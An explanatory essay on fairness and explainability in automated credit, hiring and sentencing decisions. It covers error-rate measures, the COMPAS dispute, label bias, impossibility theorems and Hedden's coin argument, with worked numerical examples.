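# Fairness and explainability in automated decisions about credit, hiring and sentencing

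## How automated decisions about credit, jobs and sentences are made

Banks, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release from jail. These models use facts about a person, such as income or past arrests, to estimate how likely that person is to default on a debt, do well in a job or commit another crime. Sometimes the estimate alone determines the decision, but often an official considers it and then decides. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists discuss the ethics of this practice under the name "algorithmic fairness". According to *Algorithmic Fairness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate is about when using such models is fair in the ordinary sense of the word, rather than in some special moral sense, and people disagree about what the ordinary sense requires. A related debate is about whether the decision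 subject, the person an institution makes such a decision about, may demand to know how it was made.

The debates about fairness and explainability both depend on how institutions build automated decision systems. Lending is a convenient example because it is fairly easy to record whether a borrower repays, and the cost of a mistake can be measured in dollars.

### From loan records to a decision

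A lender begins by choosing a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. The lender wants good customers, but no database records that quality directly, so the lender picks an event such as falling ninety days behind on payments within two years of the loan. A sixty-day rule would classify some of the same borrowers as defaulters instead of good borrowers, even if their behavior were unchanged. By convention, "positive" describes anyone who has the target outcome or whom the model expects to have it, so in lending the positives are the defaulters.

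Next the lender gathers past records, with one row for each earlier borrower that lists the facts from the application and whether the borrower defaulted. The rows cover only people whom earlier loan officers approved, with whatever prejudices they had, so nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

Next, in training, a program searches for the formula that best links the facts in the records to the outcomes. In a simple model, the formula multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The program adjusts the weights until these numbers fit the recorded defaults as closely as possible. More complex models combine the facts in ways that no person specified, which is one reason their outputs are hard to explain. The developer usually holds back some of the records to test the finished formula on borrowers whose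 records were not used in training.

The formula gives a new applicant a score, such as 0.2. If the model is good, about a fifth of applicants with that score will default, so one repaid loan cannot show that a high score was mistaken. The Encyclopedia entry makes the same point about crime, that a score of 0.7 can be accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it reoffend, even if a particular person does not.

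To turn a score into a decision, the lender has to set a threshold. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $4,000 on a default. For an applicant whose chance of default is *p*, the expected gain is 1,000(1 − *p*) − 4,000*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.2. A lender that cares only about profit will turn down everyone above that threshold. The threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs the lender, so it cannot be derived from the loan records alone. The calculation leaves out the harm that a refusal does to someone who would have repaid.

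Last, the lender acts. It may decline the flagged applicants, charge them more, lend them less or pass their files to a loan officer.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the lender tests its model on 100 past borrowers, 20 of whom defaulted. The model flags 25 as likely defaulters, and 15 of those did default.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
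| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Four rates from this table recur throughout the debate about fairness. The base rate is the share of the group that has the target outcome, here 20/100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, here 10 of the 80 borrowers who repaid, or 12.5%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, here 5 of the 20 defaulters, or 25%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 15/25, or 60%.

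The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of actual negatives, as Hedden (2021) has it in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. The Encyclopedia entry wrongly divides by everyone the model flags, which would give 10/25, or 40%. That is 100% minus the positive predictive value. The difference matters because a borrower who always repays wants to know how often the model flags such people (one time in eight), while a loan officer with a flagged file wants to know how often a flag is wrong (two times in five). The best-known dispute in the field, over a tool called COMPAS that predicts reoffending, arose because its critics and defenders were using measures that differ in just this way.

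Moving the threshold changes the error rates even if the model and scores stay the same. If the lender flags only the 12 riskiest borrowers and 9 of them defaulted, the false positive rate falls to 3/80, under 4%, while the false negative rate rises to 11/20, or 55%. The lender then rejects fewer borrowers who would have repaid but approves more loans that end in default.

Once the system is running, the lender sees only some of its mistakes. The lender finds out when borrowers it approved default, but if it declines all 25 flagged applicants, it will never learn that 10 of them would have repaid. The full table exists only for past borrowers, because all of them got their loans.

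### Hiring and sentencing

Hiring models usually predict a good outcome, whereas credit models predict default. A capable applicant whom a hiring model passes over is therefore a false negative rather than a false positive. The target outcome is also harder to measure than default. Employers have no neutral record of who was a good worker, so developers often use supervisors' ratings or past hiring decisions, which are themselves human judgments.

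Much of the automation in hiring comes early, when employers have many applications to sort. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, collected evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* (2026). Their tools range from CV screening to online assessment scoring, and employers most often use them to filter candidates at the start, National Technology News reports in *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. The ICO's main finding, which Chambers quotes in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, is that many of these employers "are likely relying on solely automated decisions", with no meaningful human involvement. In the United States, 87% of hiring managers surveyed for Resume Genius' *AI Impact on Hiring 2026* reported using AI in recruitment, most commonly to screen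 résumés. Resume Genius sells résumé tools, so the figure deserves some caution.

An outside vendor often supplies the software, and an applicant may meet the same product at many firms. One plaintiff alleges that screening software from Workday blocked him from over 100 jobs before any employer could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). The case has a class-action hearing in March 2027 (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

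Language models, the systems behind chatbots, let an employer skip most of the steps that a lender goes through. The employer can write an instruction and doesn't have to choose a target variable or collect records of past employees. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told the model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a few details of a job posting and a candidate's profile, and required a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. An answer in that form gives the employer no score to inspect and no threshold to set.

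Gao and colleagues gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes for the White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favored White names, and seven favored Black names by between 0.6 and 3.0 points, even after a correction for the number of tests. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in the later stages of training explain the reversal, though a single early model is weak evidence of a trend. They regard a gap in either direction as unfair. The models also had to answer without seeing a full job description or reasoning at length.

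Some recruiters read a model's summary of a résumé instead of the résumé itself. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that the factual parts of such summaries stayed stable when the candidate's name changed, while bias was concentrated in the parts that evaluated the candidate. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine models judge cover letters written by eleven models, for ten jobs with fifty candidates each. The judges consistently favored letters from certain models and also favored their own. An applicant can therefore lose out because of their choice of writing software, which has nothing to do with race, sex or the ability to do the job.

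In criminal justice, the state makes the decisions, and algorithms usually predict rearrest. COMPAS, which jurisdictions across the United States use for decisions on pretrial release, sentencing and parole, computes its scores from a questionnaire. According to Hedden, the questions cover prior arrests, criminal behavior among friends and family, employment, housing, substance use and personality, but not race. A judge or parole board receives the score and makes the final decision. A false positive can lead to months of incarceration for someone who would not have committed a crime.

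### When the record is not what matters

A model can fit its records very well and still mislead, because the recorded outcome may differ from what the institution cares about. Some such measurement error is unavoidable, but it becomes a moral problem when the gap is wider for one group than for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who wants reliable staff and judges reliability by references from previous employers. If those employers are quicker to call a woman unreliable than a man who misses work equally often, a model trained on the references will learn the prejudice too.

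Arrest records raise the same worry, since an arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the suspect did. Suppose 100 people commit an offense in a given year in each of two neighborhoods of 1,000 people. Police patrol the first neighborhood heavily and arrest 40 of the offenders there, but only 20 in the second. The base rate of offending is 10% in both, but the base rate of arrest is 4% in the first and 2% in the second. A model that predicts arrest perfectly will rate residents of the first neighborhood as twice as risky. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls this label bias ("label" is another word for the target variable) and cites evidence that policing concentrates on poorer neighborhoods and so skews US crime data against Black people. One partial remedy is to predict only arrests for violent crime, which many researchers think are less skewed.

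*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more information can make its scores worse. Suppose two people, one from each of the neighborhoods above, have two past arrests each. Two arrests suggest about five offenses where police catch 40% of them, and about ten where they catch 20%. The person from the heavily patrolled area has probably offended less and, if past conduct is a guide, will offend less in future. But a model that knows the neighborhood will give that person the higher score, because another arrest is more likely there. The paper proves a general version of this result. In the simplest case, developers should leave out an input if, among people who are alike in the other inputs, it rises with the recorded outcome (here, arrests) and falls with the true one (offending), or the reverse.

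It is hard to establish whether real arrest data meet that condition, because nobody observes all crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county but had to simulate the true offenses. The model without neighborhood data did better when they assumed that people arrested in high-policing areas offend less than others of the same age and record, and worse when they assumed that such people offend sufficiently more. Developers therefore have to make assumptions about policing when they choose a model's inputs.

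The clearest evidence on skewed targets comes from health care, because hospitals record both illness and spending. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The developers had left race out of the inputs and chosen each patient's medical costs in the coming year as the target variable.

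The model predicted costs almost equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%. Their blood pressure, diabetes and anemia were also worse at a given score. Because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate their needs. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and inflexible jobs, lower trust in doctors, and doctors' own behavior.

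To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured need by the number of chronic conditions, which may miss illness among people with poor access to care because a diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor. The laboratory results show a gap in the same direction, so the way conditions were counted is unlikely to explain it.

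Changing what the model predicted removed much of the racial disparity. When the team trained new models on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

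Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later extended the finding using a synthetic version of the hospital data. They kept cost as the target but withheld past costs and demographic facts from the model. At every program size, this model identified more patients with serious needs than the full model did, and it enrolled more Black patients. A developer who has to use a poor target can therefore still limit the damage through the choice of inputs. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) lists studies that report racial bias in language models when they answer medical questions, recommend treatment or write radiology reports. These patterns are related to the 2019 result but don't replicate it, since no one had set these models to predict cost.

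### Predictions, decisions and two kinds of complaint

The hospital case involved predicting how much a patient would cost and deciding whether to offer that patient extra care. Hedden insists on separating predictions from decisions, because a perfectly fair prediction can be used for an unfair purpose, and one prediction can be used for many purposes or none. Suppose a risk tool wrongly flags more Black prisoners than White ones. That looks unfair to the Black prisoners if flagged prisoners are held longer, but the same errors no longer look like a wrong against them if flagged prisoners get a place in a helpful program.

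Turning a prediction into a decision always requires a further assumption. Health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from extra care, which no forecast of need can establish. People can also correct for a model's errors when they make the decision, though they may not. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of risk scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, while picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have produced 26.9%.

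People may also object to a decision on different grounds. In 1974 the philosopher Joel Feinberg observed that what a person is due sometimes depends on how others fare and sometimes does not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this distinction to sort the literature on algorithms. A comparative complaint is that a person fared worse than others did, for example because a lender's model wrongly flags reliable borrowers from one group twice as often as those from another. A non-comparative complaint is that a person fared worse than anyone in that position should, for example because the lender relied on a debt that belonged to someone else or refused to give any reason. US constitutional law makes a roughly similar division between equal protection and due process. Some writers use "fairness" only for comparative complaints and call the rest matters of justice.

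One way to tell comparative complaints from other complaints is to ask whether treating other people worse would resolve them. A lender could equalize two groups' false positive rates by wrongly refusing more borrowers from the favored group, which would remove the comparative complaint about those rates. But the borrower who lost a loan over a stranger's debt would be no better off. A lender could even decide every application by tossing a coin. The error rates would match, but half of the reliable borrowers in each group would be refused, and they could still say that a bank owes its applicants more care.

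## Statistical measures of fairness and why they conflict

People who complain that a model treats one group worse than another usually cite a statistic that is worse for that group. They disagree about which statistic matters, and much of the disagreement goes back to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The news organization ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and compared them with later arrest records. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The journalists treated defendants who scored above 4 as flagged. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but ignored traffic tickets and arrests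 for missing a court date. The counts and error rates below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, and the base rates and shares flagged are calculated from those counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
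| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the White ones as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the White ones as lower risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

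Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own figures support this, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged White defendants reoffended. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was describing how well the test serves its customers, mainly judges, and that things look very different to defendants the test wrongly classified.

*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, September 2016) reanalyzed the records of 5,278 of the defendants. It applied a standard from educational and psychological testing, by which a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. In the low-risk band, 29% of White and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 53% and 56% in the medium band and 73% and 75% in the high band. Adding race to a defendant's score, age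 and sex did not significantly improve the predictions. Among both White and Black defendants, a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70% of the time.

Flores and colleagues also made several objections to ProPublica's method. One was that Northpointe had designed the reoffending scales for people under supervision after a conviction, whereas these defendants were awaiting trial. That criticism applies more to the county than to the journalists, who were studying the tool as the county used it. Another was that ProPublica had reduced a three-band scale to two by counting medium scores as flags. But Flores and colleagues' own tables show that the choice of cutoff does not explain the disparity. With medium scores counted, the false positive rates were 42% for Black defendants and 22% for White defendants. With only high scores counted, the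 rates fell to 14% and 5%, but the ratio between them rose from about two to almost three.

Criminal history explains part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. Among defendants of the same age and sex with similar prior records and charges, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

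*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had misapplied a cutoff date, which left too many reoffenders in its dataset. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake distorts the predictive values that Northpointe relied on, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Label bias may also affect every comparison in the table, since both sides relied on arrest records. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people counted as false positives probably did reoffend.

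### Three families of criteria

Researchers have proposed many statistical criteria of fairness, but most of them belong to one of three families.

One family of measures requires that a score or flag mean the same thing for every group. The strict version, calibration within groups, requires each score to equal the share of people with that score who have the target outcome, so that in every group 20% of the people with a score of 0.2 have it. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10 rather than probabilities, so Chouldechova uses a looser version, which requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. COMPAS roughly meets it. Northpointe used the matching criterion for flags, predictive parity, which requires the same positive predictive value in each group.

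A calibrated score can still violate predictive parity. Suppose a court flags everyone with a score above 0.5, and the only scores above that line are 0.6 and 0.9. In one group, 80 flagged people have a score of 0.6 and 20 have a score of 0.9, so 66 of the 100 will reoffend. In another group the numbers are reversed, so 84 of the 100 will reoffend. People with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but the rate among all flagged people differs.

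Another family of measures compares people who turn out to have the same outcome. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, and COMPAS meets neither requirement. The corresponding criteria for scores are called balance. Balance for the negative class requires that people without the outcome have the same average score in every group, and balance for the positive class requires the same for people with the outcome.

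The last family of criteria concerns selection rates. Statistical parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group, whatever the members go on to do. COMPAS fails this criterion too, since it flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants. An employer can check statistical parity without knowing which rejected applicants would have done well, which is a practical advantage over the other criteria. Chouldechova considers it suitable for jobs and university admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

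When base rates differ, statistical parity conflicts with both of the other families. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, show this for average scores. If a score is calibrated within groups, its average in each group equals the group's base rate, so groups with base rates of 50% and 30% must have average scores of 0.5 and 0.3. Balance also makes the averages differ. If reoffenders average 0.7 and everyone else averages 0.3 in both groups, the overall averages are 0.50 and 0.42, because the first group has a higher proportion of reoffenders. The overall averages can be equal only if the score is the same on average for reoffenders and others, which would make it useless.

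### Why equal meaning and equal error rates conflict

The COMPAS dispute was about whether a risk assessment tool should satisfy predictive parity or equalized odds. Chouldechova proved that no imperfect tool can satisfy both when base rates differ between groups.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The number who have the outcome is *pN*, and the tool correctly flags all of them except the false negatives, which makes *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate, FPR:

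FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so the false positive rates must differ if the base rates do.

For example, suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Since 60% of flags are correct, it must also wrongly flag 200 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 300 people will reoffend and the tool flags 180 of them. It must also wrongly flag 120 of the 700 who will not, a false positive rate of 17%.

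The developer can choose which inequality to accept. Keeping the PPV and the false positive rate equal means letting the false negative rates differ. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders to make the Black false positive rate match the White rate this way. Keeping the PPV and the false negative rate equal leaves the false positive rates unequal, as in the example. The developer can also equalize both error rates and give up predictive parity, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in some cases. In the example, a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups would produce a PPV of 67% in one group and 46% in the other. A judge who knew this would have reason to take a flag less seriously for the second group.

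The choice of fairness measure affects how long people spend in jail. Suppose a court gives flagged defendants twelve months and everyone else no jail time. Chouldechova shows that, among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. At the rates ProPublica found, Black non-reoffenders would serve about two and a half months more on average than White non-reoffenders. Black reoffenders would also serve over two months more on average than White reoffenders, because COMPAS flags a larger share of them.

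Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem for scores. If a scoring method satisfies calibration within groups, balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class, then either perfect prediction is possible or the groups have the same base rate.

The proof begins with calibration, which makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If one group has a base rate of 50% and the other 30%, the equation becomes *x* = 1 − *y* for the first and *x* = 3/7 × (1 − *y*) for the second. Both equations can hold only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0. Everyone who has the outcome then gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0,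 which is perfect prediction.

When the base rates are equal, a lender can satisfy all three conditions by giving every applicant the base rate as their score. This would not help the lender choose between applicants. More informative scores may also satisfy the conditions, but equal base rates do not guarantee this.

The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's estimates. It assumes that whoever assigns the scores already knows the true risk for each combination of recorded facts, so collecting more records of the same kind would not avoid the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

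### How accuracy limits unfairness

The impossibility theorems rule out perfect fairness by these criteria, but a developer also needs to know how large the violations must be. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives an equation relating the size of the violations to the model's accuracy. The equation applies to any globally calibrated score, meaning that across all groups combined, 20% of people with a score of 0.2 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Such a score may still be miscalibrated within each group.

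The equation uses two kinds of gap between groups. Miscalibration is the difference in how often people with the same score have the outcome. Imbalance is the difference in average score among people with the same outcome, measured separately for those who have the target outcome and those who don't. Each gap gets a weight that depends on how many people have that score or outcome and how evenly they are divided between the groups. If *q* is the first group's share of those people, the weight is their share of the whole population times *q*(1 − *q*), so a score that only one group receives has no weight. The identity is:

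weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0. The difference in group share is the first group's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of the people who don't. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

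Suppose a lender has two groups of 1,000 borrowers, with default rates of 50% and 30%, and gives everyone a score of 0.4, the overall default rate. The mean squared error is 0.24. The first group makes up 62.5% of defaulters and 41.7% of non-defaulters, a difference of 0.208, so the budget is 0.24 × 0.208 = 0.05. Everyone has the same score, so there is no imbalance and the whole budget is miscalibration. People with a score of 0.4 default 50% of the time in one group and 30% in the other, and this gap of 0.2, multiplied by its weight of 0.25, gives 0.05.

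Now suppose the lender scores each borrower at the default rate of their group, 0.5 or 0.3. This score is calibrated within groups and slightly more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.23, but it almost entirely replaces one kind of unfairness with another. The budget shrinks to 0.048, and all of it is now imbalance, because a borrower who would have repaid gets a score of 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in the other.

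For a given population and target outcome, the difference in group share is fixed, so the total can change only if accuracy does. A fairness method that doesn't change accuracy can only convert imbalance into miscalibration or the reverse, and one that reduces accuracy makes the total larger. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, although people often describe them as competing goals. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues also follows from the identity. If all the gaps are zero, the right-hand side must be zero too, so either the model makes no errors or the base rates are equal.

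However, the budget is a net figure, so gaps with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose two equally large groups each have a default rate of 50%. The lender predicts perfectly for the first group, giving defaulters a score of 1 and everyone else 0, but knows nothing about the second group and gives all its members 0.5. Compared with the first group, scores in the second are 0.5 too high for people who would repay and 0.5 too low for defaulters. These gaps cancel, so the budget is zero, even though reliable borrowers in the second group have an obvious complaint. A more accurate model therefore has a smaller net total but may still have larger gaps for some people. Elzayn and Goldin do not claim that one gap morally offsets another, and they suggest that a regulator could aim to reduce the largest gap or the sum of the gaps' absolute values.

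The researchers tested the identity on COMPAS data and three other standard datasets. In the COMPAS experiments, they trained four kinds of model with varying numbers of input facts. As they added facts, accuracy rose and total unfairness fell, closely following the predicted line, while each kind of gap's share of the total changed. Because the identity is a mathematical truth, this result mainly confirms that it can be estimated well from a limited sample. A test of existing fairness methods from two widely used software toolkits was more informative. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and raise the total. When the researchers penalized a model for imbalance among reoffenders, that imbalance fell, but miscalibration grew and the total rose as accuracy declined.

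The conflict may disappear if the outcome is a matter of degree. Suppose a lender predicts what fraction of a debt each borrower will repay, and every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally common. The model can predict only whether a borrower will repay more than half, so it assigns 0.75 to those who will and 0.25 to those who won't. One group makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, but within each half, repayment is distributed the same way in both groups. The predictions are then calibrated, because people with the same prediction repay the same fraction on average in each group. They also satisfy balance, because people who repay the same fraction get the same prediction whichever group they belong to. Both conditions hold even though the predictions are imperfect and the groups differ on average. The result depends on a convenient pattern in the data,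 and Elzayn and Goldin, from whom the example is adapted, also describe conditions under which the impossibility returns.

### Whether the theorems make fairness impossible

Kleinberg and colleagues observe that, outside the two exceptions, people can always find a natural reason to call a set of risk scores biased. A useful model might still be fair if fairness doesn't require the rates to be exactly equal. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if developers tolerate small gaps, such as five percentage points, in the positive predictive value and both error rates.

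Chouldechova's identity shows how much this can help. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, PPVs of 62.5% and 57.5%, and false negative rates of 42.5% and 37.5%. Their false positive rates are then 34.5% and 30.8%, so the gaps in all three measures are within five points. If the second group's base rate is 30% instead, with the same PPVs and false negative rates, the false positive rates are 34.5% and 19.8%, still a large gap of 14.7 points. This is consistent with the approximate theorem, which does not specify how close the base rates must be for a given tolerance.

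Bell and colleagues counted the combinations of rates that satisfy the criteria at different base rates. With a tolerance of five points, they found many solutions for groups whose base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%. Solutions were also easier to find when flags were more reliable. They also tested five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and American census surveys, and divided people by traits such as sex, race or place of residence. For each dataset, they looked for a set of people that a model could flag while keeping the three gaps small and not lowering the PPV, which they capped at 70%. They found such a set for at least one of the sizes they tried in 29 of the 32 cases.

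The difference in base rates only partly determines whether a set can satisfy the criteria. In one exam dataset, the base rates for rural and urban students were 27% and 9%, and no set satisfied the criteria. In a survey of travel times, the largest difference between racial groups was slightly greater, at 21 points, but the base rates were higher, from 49% to 69%. In that survey, the researchers found suitable sets containing from 5% to 55% of the sample.

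These results are limited because the search used the recorded outcomes to pick people, whereas a real model has to make its predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. A fair set of flags may therefore exist even though no model could find it from an applicant's file. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that how to find such models is an open question. They also point out that dividing people by several traits at once, such as race and sex, usually widens the differences in base rates and leaves fewer solutions. A five-point gap in false positive rates may be tolerable for an offer of tutoring but not for a decision about jail.

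A more basic reply is that the theorems may not be about fairness at all. In *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu criticize the field for equating fairness with statistical measures and for treating historical data as a neutral record. They say that calling an incompatibility of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

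Their objection identifies a gap in the pessimist's argument. The mathematics shows only that, when base rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot both give scores the same meaning for every group and equalize error rates. To conclude that such a tool must be unfair, the pessimist must add the moral claim that fairness requires both. Anyone who rejects either requirement can accept the theorems and still believe that fair prediction is possible. Hedden, for instance, rejects the requirement of equal error rates. But pointing out the gap does not show which requirement is mistaken, and someone with good reasons for both could reply that fairness is sometimes impossible to achieve.

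Green (2021) argues that the impossibility arises because researchers judge fairness one decision at a time, and proposes asking instead whether an algorithm helps to reduce injustice in practice. This approach allows changes to things that the theorems treat as fixed. A court could change what happens to people the algorithm flags, and a government could address the conditions that lead to different arrest rates. As the base rates moved closer together, the conflict between the criteria would shrink. Such changes take years, and until then a court that uses risk scores still has to decide which inequality to accept.

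## Whether fairness requires equal error rates

A court that must choose between equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing for every group would find this easier if fairness required only one of them. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness does not require equal error rates, even when base rates are the same across groups.

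### The coin argument

Hedden asks when an algorithm is unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to. He takes an algorithm that is clearly fair in this sense and checks which statistical criteria it violates. His example involves coins because people disagree too much about predictions of human behavior for any real tool to be a clear case.

Suppose everyone in a population receives a weighted coin at random, and each coin has a label with its true chance of landing heads. A random process then sends each person to room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, an algorithm gives each person the number on their label as a risk score, and it predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. The argument runs as follows:

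1. This algorithm is perfectly fair.
2. It can violate every statistical criterion that researchers have proposed (Hedden lists eleven) except calibration within groups.
3. If fairness required a criterion, no perfectly fair algorithm could violate it.
4. So fairness requires none of these criteria, except perhaps calibration.

Hedden supports the first premise by pointing out that the scores do not depend on the room. The label is obviously the right fact to use, and it isn't a proxy for the room, because people were assigned to rooms at random. No other method can be expected to predict as well.

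For the second premise he gives an example. Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, landed heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, landed tails | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed heads | 1 | 4 |
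| Predicted tails, landed tails | 7 | 6 |
| Base rate | 10/20 | 10/20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Share predicted heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Average score of those who landed heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of those who landed tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

The algorithm violates equalized odds, predictive parity, statistical parity and both kinds of balance. It also makes 8 mistakes in room B and 4 in room A. It is still calibrated, because three quarters of the people with a score of 0.75 have coins that land heads, and the other scores also match the share of heads.

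The impossibility theorems do not explain this result, since they apply only when base rates differ. In Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity, the net total of unfairness is zero when base rates are equal. People whose coins land heads score 0.1675 higher on average in room A than in room B, and people whose coins land tails score 0.1675 lower. These gaps have equal weight, so they cancel. Still, people in room B get less accurate scores whether their coins land heads or tails.

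### Clear and unclear cases

The error rates differ because the cases in room A are clearer. Everyone there has a coin labelled at least 0.25 away from the threshold of 0.5, while every label in room B is within 0.1 of it. Statisticians call the general problem infra-marginality. A decision-maker who applies the same threshold to everyone treats marginal people, those close to the threshold, alike in each group. But error rates also depend on the people far from the threshold, so they can differ between groups that face the same rule.

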